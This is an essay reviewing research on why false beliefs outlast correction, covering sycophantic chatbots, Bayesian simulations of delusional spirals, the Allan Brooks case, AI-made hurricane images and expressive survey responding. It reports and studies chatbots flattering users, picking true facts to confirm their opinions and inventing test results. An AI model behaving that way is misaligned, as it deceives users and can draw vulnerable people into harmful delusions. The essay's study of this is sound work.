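Estimates of how much influence a falsehood keeps after it is corrected vary widely. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant. In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and two colleagues had estimated it at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, though from only eight research reports. Corrections in their analysis had a large effect, of 1.14 to 1.33, but the initial effect of the falsehoods was much larger. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither is a safe basis for predicting how much influence will remain in a new case.

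The 2017 analysis also found that corrections worked less well, and more of the falsehood's influence remained, when people had produced their own reasons supporting the falsehood. Walter and Tukachinsky's findings support several views. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, as the gap account predicts, and when they suited the audience's worldview, as the wishful view would predict. They worked worse when people had met the falsehood repeatedly or some time ago, as the memory account predicts.

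Chan and Albarracín reported in 2023 that correcting false claims about science raised accuracy by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, across 74 reports and about 61,000 people. The margin of error ran from −0.06 to 0.43, so corrections may have no benefit on average. Detailed corrections worked better than brief ones.

A correction could leave people more convinced than before if they respond by rehearsing their reasons. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this effect in 2010, after showing people mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded became more likely to believe that it did. This "backfire effect" became famous, and people often cite it as a reason not to argue with believers at all.

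The backfire effect has not held up as a general rule. In work published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. People of all political leanings generally moved towards the facts. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that the effect does not explain why false beliefs last, and that corrections usually help a little but wear off. Another version of the idea is that repeating a falsehood to correct it makes it more familiar and so more believable. The eye-movement study is evidence against this, since its reminders repeated the false claim and reduced its influence.

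One recent experiment with chatbots does report backfiring. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed US defence spending with a chatbot that either was neutral or framed the same facts in favour of more or less spending. About a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts hardened their position, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases.

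This is a weak reason to return to the idea that corrections backfire, because the chatbots were arguing for a policy and nobody had made a factual error. Some people's answers also change in either direction when they are asked the same question twice, so the numbers mean little without the same count for the neutral chatbot. Overall, telling a friend that a chatbot is wrong is unlikely to make things worse, but it may help less than people expect.

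### When a chatbot supplies the explanation

The firefighter students had to come up with their own reasons, whereas a chatbot usually provides reasons in the same reply as the claim. Allan Brooks, for example, did not have to work out why his idea about numbers might matter.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI-written arguments can shift people's judgement on common-sense questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For 100 such questions, GPT-4o wrote short arguments for and against the correct answer and one wrong answer. People read one or both arguments for an answer, then rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ones that people had given without reading any argument.

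An argument in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by just under half a point, from between "technically possible" and "plausible" to nearly "plausible". An argument against lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than a point. Arguing for a correct answer also lowered its rating, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people took an argument that something obvious was "plausible" as a hint that it was only plausible. If so, AI-written support does not always make a claim more convincing, but it did for the claims that people would otherwise have doubted, which are the ones that matter here.

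The ratings without arguments came from a previous study, so raters did not choose whether to see an argument, but they were not randomly assigned either. That makes this comparison somewhat weaker than the one between arguments for and against. More importantly, nobody told the raters that the argument was wrong and then asked them to rate the answer again. The experiment shows that a ready-made explanation can make a false answer more believable, but not that the effect lasts after a correction.

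AI can also change what people remember without any explanation. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, an MIT-led study, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original or altered photographs. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

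On the 12 photographs, people who had seen the originals twice gave false answers 18.9% of the time. The rate was 23.7% after videos of the originals, 31.4% after altered photographs and 38.7% after videos of altered photographs. The last group was also more confident in its false memories than the first, at 5.4 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Participants knew that the second set was "filtered", and the images were labelled as AI-enhanced. People who distrusted the media, or who knew AI filters well, did not do significantly better.

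This fits the memory account well. A person who remembers a soldier in the picture but not which version he was in will give the wrong answer in good faith. However, the control group saw the true photographs a second time, which presumably refreshed their memory, so some of the difference between the groups may come from that advantage and not from false memories in the others. The study also shows people being misled more than defending an output, because nobody told participants what the edits were before testing them.

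Applying the classic experiments to AI is therefore an inference. One weak point is that it assumes an explanation people read lasts as well as one they work out. The warehouse readers were given a cause and kept using it, which supports the assumption, but the 2017 analysis suggests that reasons people produce themselves are harder to correct. A conversation may fall between the two, since a user like Brooks asks questions and helps develop the explanation. A direct test would repeat the firefighter study with a third group that reads a chatbot's explanation instead of writing one.

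The second weak point is that laboratory retractions remove all the evidence. The researchers who had made up the evidence admitted this to the Stanford students. A chatbot user more often hears from a friend that chatbots flatter people, or from another chatbot that the theory is unlikely to be right, and neither removes all the evidence. Some of what looks like perseverance may be a reasonable response to a partial correction.

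Finally, the experiments lasted minutes, and unlike chatbot users, readers of the warehouse reports could not ask for another explanation. On the gap account, this difference matters because a user whose belief has lost its main support can get a new explanation within seconds. Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave him one when the security agencies ignored him. This danger is plausible, but no experiment discussed here measures it.

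### What this predicts about the remedies

If explanations outlast their evidence, it should make little difference whether the AI's output is good or bad news. A woman whom a chatbot has wrongly convinced that she has a serious illness would keep worrying after her doctor tells her she doesn't, much as a man it has flattered would still think he is brilliant after being corrected. The wishful-thinking view predicts that she would drop the idea with relief.

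On this view, labels should do little once someone has taken in the content. A label gives a video's origin but does not offer another explanation of the event. According to the memory account, people must also recall the label each time they think about what they saw, so its effect should fade. The MIT result is consistent with this, but every group saw the label, so the study cannot show whether it helped. Experiments on deepfake warnings are a better test because some viewers receive no warning.

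On this view, a wrong answer should be harder to correct when it comes with an explanation, even if the user had no prior opinion. Explaining why a different answer might be right should help, because people seldom think of such explanations unprompted. But Palta and colleagues' results suggest that this can also weaken correct answers. When people read arguments on both sides, correct answers lost about 0.7 points, while wrong answers ended up close to where they had started.

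Warnings should work best before people have formed an explanation. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that preparing people in advance reduces the continued-influence effect. Once they have an explanation, a general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't give them anything to replace what they believe. Ross and colleagues' longer debriefing suggests that telling people how beliefs outlive their evidence is more useful. Anderson and colleagues proposed asking people to explain how the opposite could be true, which a chatbot could easily do.

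Detailed corrections should work best, provided that they fill the gap left by the false explanation. Telling a user like Brooks that the chatbot invented the test results explains why weeks of tests seemed to succeed, which telling him only that the theory is wrong does not. Brooks's belief did end soon after he began asking about invented results. The same should apply to debunking a misleading AI-written article. Restating the false claim alongside the correction and repeating the correction later should also help. Even then, this view predicts that the false claim will keep some influence, which will show up more in people's inferences than in their answers to a direct question.

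## The view that users reason soundly from a source that agrees with them

Wishful thinking and leftover explanations are faults in the user's reasoning, but a user can go badly wrong without either. If she gets the same answer from twelve strangers, she has good reason to be confident in it. She may think twelve agreeable answers from a chatbot are equally good evidence, but the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite opinion too.

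### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether a perfect reasoner could end up deluded this way. Their simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulated world they are. Each round of her conversation with a chatbot has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so seven times in ten and voices doubt the other three.
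2. The chatbot looks at two new facts, such as the day's headlines. If vaccines are safe, each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If they are dangerous, the probabilities are the other way round.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A flattering reply is whatever would most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, and the chatbot may invent it.
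4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should move a belief.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{message})}{p(\text{safe}\mid\text{message})}=\frac{p(\text{message}\mid\text{dangerous})}{p(\text{message}\mid\text{safe})}\times\frac{p(\text{dangerous})}{p(\text{safe})}$$

The new odds that vaccines are dangerous are the old odds multiplied by how much likelier the message would be if they were dangerous than if they were safe. An impartial source's headline is alarming with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so an alarming headline multiplies the odds by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% reaches 60% after one alarming headline, 88% after five, 98.9% after eleven and just over 99% after twelve, when the odds are about 130 to 1. A reassuring headline divides the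 odds by 1.5 and cancels an alarming one, so she needs 12 more alarming headlines than reassuring ones to pass 99%.

Her arithmetic is faultless. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot chooses what to report without regard to her opinion.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot flattered, from never to always, in steps of 10 percentage points. At each setting they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted the users who at any point became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. With an impartial chatbot this happened in fewer than 1 conversation in 100, because it took a long run of misleading headlines. Flattery in one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the users became sure of the falsehood and the rest generally became sure of the truth, because no real facts reached them and chance decided which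 opinion they settled on. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found false certainty in 44.5% of conversations when the chatbot flattered 80% of the time.

A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but at every setting above zero it misled fewer than the flattering one did. The extra harm therefore came from fitting the reply to the user's opinion.

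### Why honest facts and forewarned users are not enough

Chandra and colleagues next stopped the chatbot from inventing anything, but still let it choose which of its two headlines to report. False certainty became rarer, but it was still more common the more often the chatbot flattered. Even when the chatbot flattered one time in ten, the rate was significantly higher than the rate with an impartial chatbot.

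The chatbot can mislead the user just by choosing between two true headlines, because the two often disagree. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot gives her an alarming headline 40% of the time. A chatbot that looks for an alarming headline will find one in the pair 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who keeps voicing this opinion will therefore see about 64 alarming headlines and 36 reassuring ones per hundred, and count 28 more for her opinion than against it. A user who is still undecided gets mostly reassuring headlines, because half of the time she voices the true opinion and the chatbot supports it. Once her confidence that vaccines are safe drops below about 29%, she gets mostly alarming ones, so an unlucky run of early headlines can mislead her permanently.

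The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might flatter her. She did not know how often it did, so she started by treating every rate as equally likely, then used the conversation to estimate the rate and judge whether vaccines were safe. False certainty became much rarer, but when the chatbot flattered between 10% and 50% of the time, it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Heavier flattery was easy to spot, and users who spotted it learned nothing from the chatbot, so their belief that vaccines were safe stayed near 50%.

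With both remedies in place, some false certainty still remained, and the truthful flatterer misled forewarned users more often than the one that made things up. The model's own probabilities show why. Suppose a user starts at 50%, voices the same opinion twelve times and hears agreement every time. If she knows exactly how often the chatbot flatters, she should end up this confident:

| How often the chatbot flatters | Chatbot that may invent facts | Chatbot that reports only true facts |
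|---|---|---|
| Never | 99% | 99% |
| Half the time | 83% | 98% |
| 80% of the time | 63% | 97% |
| Always | 50% | 96% |

Agreement from a chatbot that invents facts is weak evidence, and a user who knows this can ignore it. A chatbot that flatters but states only true facts can agree with her only when a supporting fact exists, so its agreement is still good evidence. She is right to be swayed by it, even though it will occasionally mislead her. She should give its contradictions more weight, because a truthful chatbot that always flatters contradicts her only when both headlines go against her. But she doesn't know how often the chatbot flatters, and one that flatters a little looks much like an honest one agreeing with a user who happens to be right.

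Chandra and colleagues compare this to "Bayesian persuasion", which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who can choose how to investigate, but must report the result truthfully, can get 60% of defendants convicted by choosing an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Exactly half of those implicated are then guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even knowing how the investigation works.

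The judge is right about the odds, though, and the forewarned user usually is too. Someone who is 99% sure should expect to be wrong about one time in a hundred. If a user correctly understands how the chatbot works, probability theory implies that her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the flattery rates she considers possible. The published results are on this scale. The trade publication PPC Land points out that the chart for forewarned users stops at 1.5%, while the one for trusting users runs to 60%. In Konigsberg's shorter simulations, the rate for forewarned users stayed below 0.2%. Chandra and colleagues rightly reply that even a tiny rate matters when a billion people use chatbots. But their model explains trusting users far better than it explains those who, like Allan Brooks, suspected flattery and carried on.

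### A number puzzle with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In their analysis, a rational person has some initial evidence, $d_0$, forms a hypothesis and tells the chatbot, which replies with an example, $d_1$. If the example comes from the real world, repeating the process leads her to the hypothesis that best fits the facts. If the chatbot instead makes up an example that would be typical if her hypothesis were true, the average belief in any hypothesis $h$ across many such people does not change:

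$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

Each person's own belief does change, because she keeps seeing examples that fit her guess. Suppose a hundred people each think there is a 30% chance that the true hypothesis is right. After long conversations with such a chatbot, about 30 of them will be nearly certain of it and about 70 will be nearly certain of something false, so the group as a whole is no closer to the truth.

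Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Most people first think of a narrower rule, such as "numbers going up by two". Participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. They then guessed and rated again, saw one more sequence and gave a final answer. All the sequences were meant to obey the true rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose them.

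| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to be enthusiastic and validating, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one designed to confirm people's guesses, although nobody had asked it to confirm them. It misled people without saying anything false, like the truthful flatterer in the simulations.

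The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on whether people found the rule. People who saw sequences that contradicted their guesses were not significantly more likely to find the rule than people who saw sequences that fitted. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, which may have distorted the comparison somewhat. The experiment also does not show that people reasoned soundly, because Bayes' rule and ordinary confirmation bias would both lead someone who trusts the source to become more confident after seeing examples that fit.

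### Do real users get carried away?

If flattery worked on people as it does on the trusting simulated user, talking to a chatbot should push them further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed expected this, but the experiment showed the opposite.

In one experiment, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, they were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, to talk to a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Although 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, talking to it narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions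 by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without a chat. It also made people's answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

Added flattery weakened this benefit. The chatbot with the extra instructions drew 77% of its arguments from the user's side, and people who talked to it ended up about as far apart as those who had not chatted. Flattery therefore pulled people towards their original leaning, but the useful information in the chats offset this effect.

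Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and allow for it, as a reader might subtract a star from the ratings of a critic who is always one star too generous. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits this idea, though frequent users may differ in other ways. If they are right, users reason even better than Chandra and colleagues' trusting user, and that protects them. But users can't recover any information from a chatbot that simply repeats their opinion, because its answers don't depend on the facts.

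The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the simulations concern the small share of people who become certain of something false, while the experiment measured averages. If three in a thousand participants had been prone to delusion, the averages would not have shown it. The experiment's chats lasted at most four minutes and concerned choices in which few people had much personal stake. Cheng and colleagues did find that flattery shifted people's judgements of their own quarrels, but only relative to criticism.

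It is also unclear how much real chatbots flatter in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70%. Citing the same research, Batista and Griffiths report that AI models under pressure changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Conlon and Schwardmann gave their opening questions to 102 other AI models, some released in 2026. All favoured the user's side, but about three quarters did so less than the chatbot in the experiment, and this tendency showed no upward trend after 2024.

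Chat logs from people who did spiral look more like the simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages and found delusional content in 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots'. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This supports the feedback loop that the simulations assume, though with so many messages even a slight influence would be statistically significant. The result doesn't show how common such spirals are, because these users had already become deluded.

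The feedback loop between user and chatbot doesn't require sound reasoning, though. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 36.3% of chatbot messages summarized the user's own words back to them, and 37.5% described users or their ideas as having grand significance. A perfect reasoner would not count a paraphrase of her own opinion as new evidence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, people who had been certain of an answer often changed their beliefs substantially when the AI contradicted them. This would be impossible under Bayes' rule, where a probability of zero stays at zero, although some participants may have said "certain" when they meant "nearly certain". Telling participants much more about how the AI arrived at its recommendations also made little difference to how they updated their beliefs.

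### What the simulated user cannot do

The simulated user has no other source of information, nobody else to talk to and no way to leave. She also starts undecided. A user who gave herself a one in a thousand chance of having made a great discovery would need 29 net confirmations to reach 99%, and a few evenings of chatting could supply them. In the model, however, she would raise the idea only one time in a thousand, and the chatbot would agree with her doubts the other 999 times. Something else must make a real user keep raising an idea she thinks is unlikely, and wanting it to be true is an obvious candidate.

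Outside evidence would help the simulated user, but perhaps less than expected. Suppose she is 99% sure of her idea after twelve confirmations, then shows it to an expert who is twenty times more likely to reject it if it is wrong than if it is right. If the expert rejects it, her confidence should fall only to 87%. A second, independent rejection should lower it to 24%. After the first rejection she looks like someone stubbornly defending a falsehood, but she is reasoning correctly from what she has heard, apart from trusting the chatbot too much. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' work with equations in which flattery beyond a critical level gives the user two stable states, one of them deluded. Strong enough outside evidence can move her from the deluded state to the other.

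Konigsberg added a second person to the simulation, who listens to the user for ten rounds after her conversation with the chatbot and assumes she is an ordinary honest informant. If the chatbot always flattered, the listener ended up 11 percentage points less confident in the truth than if it was impartial. Forewarned users affected their listeners nearly as much as trusting ones, and Konigsberg concludes that forewarned users pass on a hidden bias. But a forewarned user who had learned nothing would also leave her listener worse informed than one who had learned the truth from an impartial chatbot, so the figure doesn't show that she spreads falsehoods. The listener also never argues back, so the simulation doesn't test whether a sceptical friend could help.

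Users who find the flattery tiresome will probably leave early, which protects them, while those who find it convincing will stay. Long conversations will therefore contain unusually many believers.

### Reasoning well and looking well

Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusional spiralling is not a sign of lazy or irrational thinking. Their simulations show only that it need not be. A person can draw the right conclusion from the evidence she has and still have done a poor job of collecting it, and the simulations don't test for this because their user never chooses where to look for evidence.

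Philosophers disagree about whether people who gather evidence poorly are believing irrationally. On one view, the norms of rational belief concern only how well a belief fits the evidence a person has, and failing to look for more is at most imprudent or immoral. Flores and Woodard argued against this in 2023, saying that norms of rationality also apply to gathering evidence. The Victorian mathematician William Clifford took a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, he thought people had a duty over time to seek out evidence and stay open to those who disagreed with them. By Clifford's standard, someone who spends three weeks consulting one chatbot could be at fault even if she updates her beliefs perfectly after every reply.

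But checking takes effort, so people have to choose which answers to check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses what happens when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Mistakes that match users' expectations are then more likely to go unnoticed, which rewards AI systems for leaning towards what users already think. Under some conditions, checking surprising answers more often is the best approach for a perfectly rational user.

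### What this predicts about the remedies

On this view, labelling a chatbot's replies as AI-made should have no effect, because users already know that they are. But a viewer who trusts a label on a fabricated video should stop treating the video as evidence at all, both when answering direct questions and when drawing inferences. If the video still influenced such viewers, sound reasoning from a bad source could not fully explain their beliefs.

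A flattering chatbot selects its explanations, like its answers, to agree with the user. Unless the user can check an explanation herself, it should make wrong answers more convincing by the same amount as right ones. Requiring the chatbot to present the facts on both sides should help more than requiring it to cite sources, because it can mislead with true facts if it chooses which ones to present.

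On this view, "AI can make mistakes" is a poor warning because it suggests that errors are random, when the problem is that the chatbot tends to agree with the user's opinion. It would be better to warn users that the chatbot might have agreed with the opposite opinion. Users could also see this by asking the question both ways. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot will usually say yes whether someone asks if films are getting longer or shorter. The timing of the warning should not matter, since a perfect reasoner can reinterpret everything she has already heard. The other two views predict that late warnings work worse, so comparing early and late warnings is a good way to test this view against them.

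If this view is right, corrections should work equally well on welcome and unwelcome falsehoods, and better when they come from a source the user considers independent of the chatbot. Their effect should also depend heavily on what they say. Refuting one of the simulated user's twelve confirmations would lower her confidence only from 99.2% to 98.9%, while showing her that the chatbot would have agreed whatever she said would return it to 50%.

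## The view that defenders know it is false and mean something else

The explanations so far apply to people who believe the outputs they defend. Others may defend an output they don't believe, because what they want to express doesn't depend on whether it is real. This view does little to explain the case of Allan Brooks, who evidently believed his theory. It is more plausible for political pictures and videos, which people share with an audience.

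### The girl with the puppy

Hurricane Helene hit the southeastern United States in late September 2024, and within days an AI-made picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy, was spreading on social media. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found several versions with different clothes, boats and puppy markings, including one in which the girl had a malformed hand.

Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, posted the picture on X on October 3 and wrote, "This picture has been seared into my mind. My heart hurts." A community note, a correction written by X users, later pointed to an unnatural sheen and a man who seemed to be missing a limb, according to NBC News' *Fake images of hurricane survivors have become a bizarre meme*. Kremer then wrote, "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter." Both OPB's *AI-generated images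 have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024) and Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* place this remark after people had exposed the picture as fake. She left the post up and called the picture emblematic of the pain people were living through. Senator Mike Lee of Utah deleted his own post, Michigan Public (2024) reports.

404 Media's *Hurricane Helene and the 'Fuck It' Era of AI-Generated Slop* presents Kremer as knowing the picture was fake and not caring, but she said only that she did not know where it came from.

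In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong, realistically altered to show her in tears after her arrest. Fortune (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original, so anyone could compare the two. A White House official wrote in reply to critics that the "memes will continue". Here too, the defence was that literal accuracy was irrelevant. Both incidents involve the American right, and two examples cannot show whether other political groups do this less.

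### What a defender may mean

People who shared the Helene picture seem to have meant different things by it. The Dispatch reports that Philip Anderson, an activist with more than 130,000 followers on X, wrote that the girl had lost her family in the hurricane. He was claiming that it happened. In a second post, Kremer claimed only that things like this happen. Gerry Callahan, a conservative radio host, wrote that every journalist in New York would have the picture as phone wallpaper if a Republican were in the White House. He was mostly showing which side he was on.

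Proof that the picture is AI-made refutes "it happened" but barely affects "things like this happen", because Helene did devastate families and people know that without the picture. Only evidence about the general claim can refute it, though that evidence is sometimes easy to get. For example, Digital Camera World quotes a user who posted the picture with the claim that the federal disaster agency, FEMA, had spent all its money on illegal immigrants, which anyone can check against FEMA's accounts. No fact can refute "I am on this side", because it isn't a claim about the world, but a correction might make the picture too embarrassing to share.

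People who defend a picture by saying "things like this happen" may also be relying on the picture more than they suppose. Someone who has seen a dozen fake pictures of abandoned children may think abandonment is far more common than it is. If that person then says the fakes stand for a larger truth, the fakes may be the main reason they believe it. It is useful to ask such defenders what they know about the matter apart from the picture.

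Followers may also take a post differently than its author intended. A communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people who are always online would recognise the altered photograph as a meme, but their grandparents might not. A correction can still help people who took a picture literally, even if it does nothing for the person who posted it.

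### Wrong answers on purpose

Political scientists call it expressive responding when people support their side by giving a survey answer they don't believe. The clearest demonstration followed Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017, when his press secretary said the crowd had been the largest ever. Photographs showed that Barack Obama's 2009 crowd was much larger.

*This is what Trump voters said* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) reports a survey of 1,388 American adults, carried out two and three days after the ceremony. Respondents saw unlabeled photographs of the two crowds. Half were asked which president each photograph belonged to, and 41% of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of nonvoters. Many of those who got it wrong may not have known the answer. The other half were asked which photograph had more people in it. Anyone could see the answer,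 but 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters.

A few people in any survey click carelessly, so the 2% and 3% are a rough baseline. That leaves about one Trump voter in eight who probably gave a false answer on purpose. The other 85% answered correctly, even though the answer was awkward for their side. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the survey more than two years after the inauguration and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

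This method works only when nobody could sincerely believe the wrong answer, and a person who says the girl in the boat is real may believe it. In a study published in 2015, John Bullock, Alan Gerber and two colleagues used a method that suits less obvious questions. They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with politically convenient wrong answers, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president, and paid a randomly chosen group for correct answers. If people give wrong answers to support their party, even a small payment gives them a reason to stop. The payments cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%.

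The effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that many people who gave partisan answers had no idea and chose whatever suited their party, without either believing it or lying. Payment may also make people think harder, so a smaller partisan gap does not prove that they had been misreporting their beliefs. For example, a Republican who thinks a Democratic president is bad at the job might sincerely infer that unemployment has risen. When paid, the same Republican might recall that his own sister found work easily. Payment would then have reduced motivated reasoning.

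### How common it is

Later research suggests that expressive responding is real but modest. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents. Without any treatment, Democrats and Republicans differed by an average of 19% of the answer scale. Techniques that discourage insincere answers reduced this gap to about 14%. Paying people for correct answers cut it by about a third, while simply asking them to be honest did much less. Strong partisans were no more prone to expressive responding than weak ones, which is odd if it is a form of cheering.

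The remaining gap is not necessarily sincere, because a small payment may not outweigh the pleasure of backing one's side. But studies of particular claims suggest that most people mean what they say. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested belief in the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election by letting people bet on whether Trump would be president on a future date. Paying for the "right" answer would have been a poor test, because respondents who distrusted the researchers could have earned money by guessing what the researchers thought. About 80% of the Republicans who predicted in November 2020 that Trump would overturn the result appeared to be sincere, as did more than 90% of those who predicted in July 2021 that evidence of fraud would return him to office.

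Five other tests, including anonymous answers and pleas for honesty, did not significantly change how many people endorsed the fraud claim. But only about half of those who endorsed it were confident, and the rest thought it was probably true. Kremer's remark that she did not know where the picture came from would fit this partial belief as well as it fits knowing the picture was fake.

Two later studies also suggest that people mostly believe what they say in surveys. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, summarises an eight-wave survey around the 2020 election, which found that people largely believed the falsehoods they reported believing. In 2025 Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to forecast economic statistics that the government had not yet published, and offered some of them $2 for a correct forecast. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive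 responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and by 0.38 with it. The difference between these gaps was not significant, even though the bonus led people to take longer and look up more.

None of these experiments involved AI outputs. Unlike a survey answer, a post can also win followers and approval from people on the same side. OPB quotes Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University professor who has written a book about online influencers, describing AI images in the 2024 campaign as "a way to signal interest and support for a candidate". Expressive defence may therefore be more common on social media than in surveys, but these figures don't measure the difference.

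### Labels that changed beliefs and left sharing alone

If people share pictures for reasons other than their literal truth, then convincing them that a picture is AI-made should not stop them from sharing it. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues showed 911 people eight images laid out as social media posts. Four were real and four were AI-made or edited, including one of police officers holding Trump and one of Angela Merkel dancing with Vladimir Putin. A control group saw no labels, and ten other groups each saw a different label design on all eight images.

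People who saw labels were more likely to think the images were AI-made. The most effective label, the words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture, raised this belief by about 0.45 standard deviations. But the labels did not significantly change how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share the posts. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness to share the political images averaged 2.23 without labels and 2.18 with them. For the entertainment images, it averaged 1.85 without labels and 2.04 with them. Participants still tended to agree that the label had made them think before engaging.

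We would expect this result if sharing has little to do with believing, but weaknesses in the experiment could also have produced it. People were reluctant to engage with any of the images, and averages for liking and commenting were all below 1.8, so labels had little room to lower them. The control group had only 81 people, too few to rule out a modest effect. Half the labelled images were real photographs, and Gamage and colleagues did not report engagement with the fake ones separately. Participants also had no particular attachment to the pictures, unlike someone under attack for posting one.

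### Whether the symbolic meaning came first

Sceptics can reply that people say "it stands for the truth" once someone has caught them. On this reading, Kremer took the picture for a real photograph, found out that it was not, and chose a meaning that let her keep the post. The news reports show the order of her statements but not what she thought when she made the first one. Her first caption fits either reading, because her heart could hurt for a real girl or for hurricane victims in general. Lee's deletion is also ambiguous, since he may have cared about the truth or just disliked the criticism.

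People who retreat in this way may be sincere. The students in the firefighter study also thought it irrelevant that their evidence had been invented. Someone who says "It doesn't matter" may likewise still hold the general belief that the picture strengthened, even after giving up the picture itself.

In an individual case, the best evidence is how the person acted before the correction. Anyone who asked who the girl was, tried to send her money or described what had happened to her family must have thought she existed, and could not credibly say later that the picture was only a symbol. Someone who introduced it from the start as an AI illustration did not need it to be real.

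An experiment could show how often people who share a fake picture mean it as a symbol from the start, and how often they say so only after being corrected. Researchers would find people who had just shared a fake picture and ask a random half what they meant by it before telling them it was fake. They would tell the other half it was fake before asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100 people choose "it's a symbol" when asked before the correction and 60 in 100 when asked after. The correction would then have produced about 40 of the 60 symbolic answers, and at most 20 would reflect what the sharers had meant all along. If the two figures were equal, the charge that sharers retreat to symbolism when corrected would fail.

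### Consequences for the four remedies
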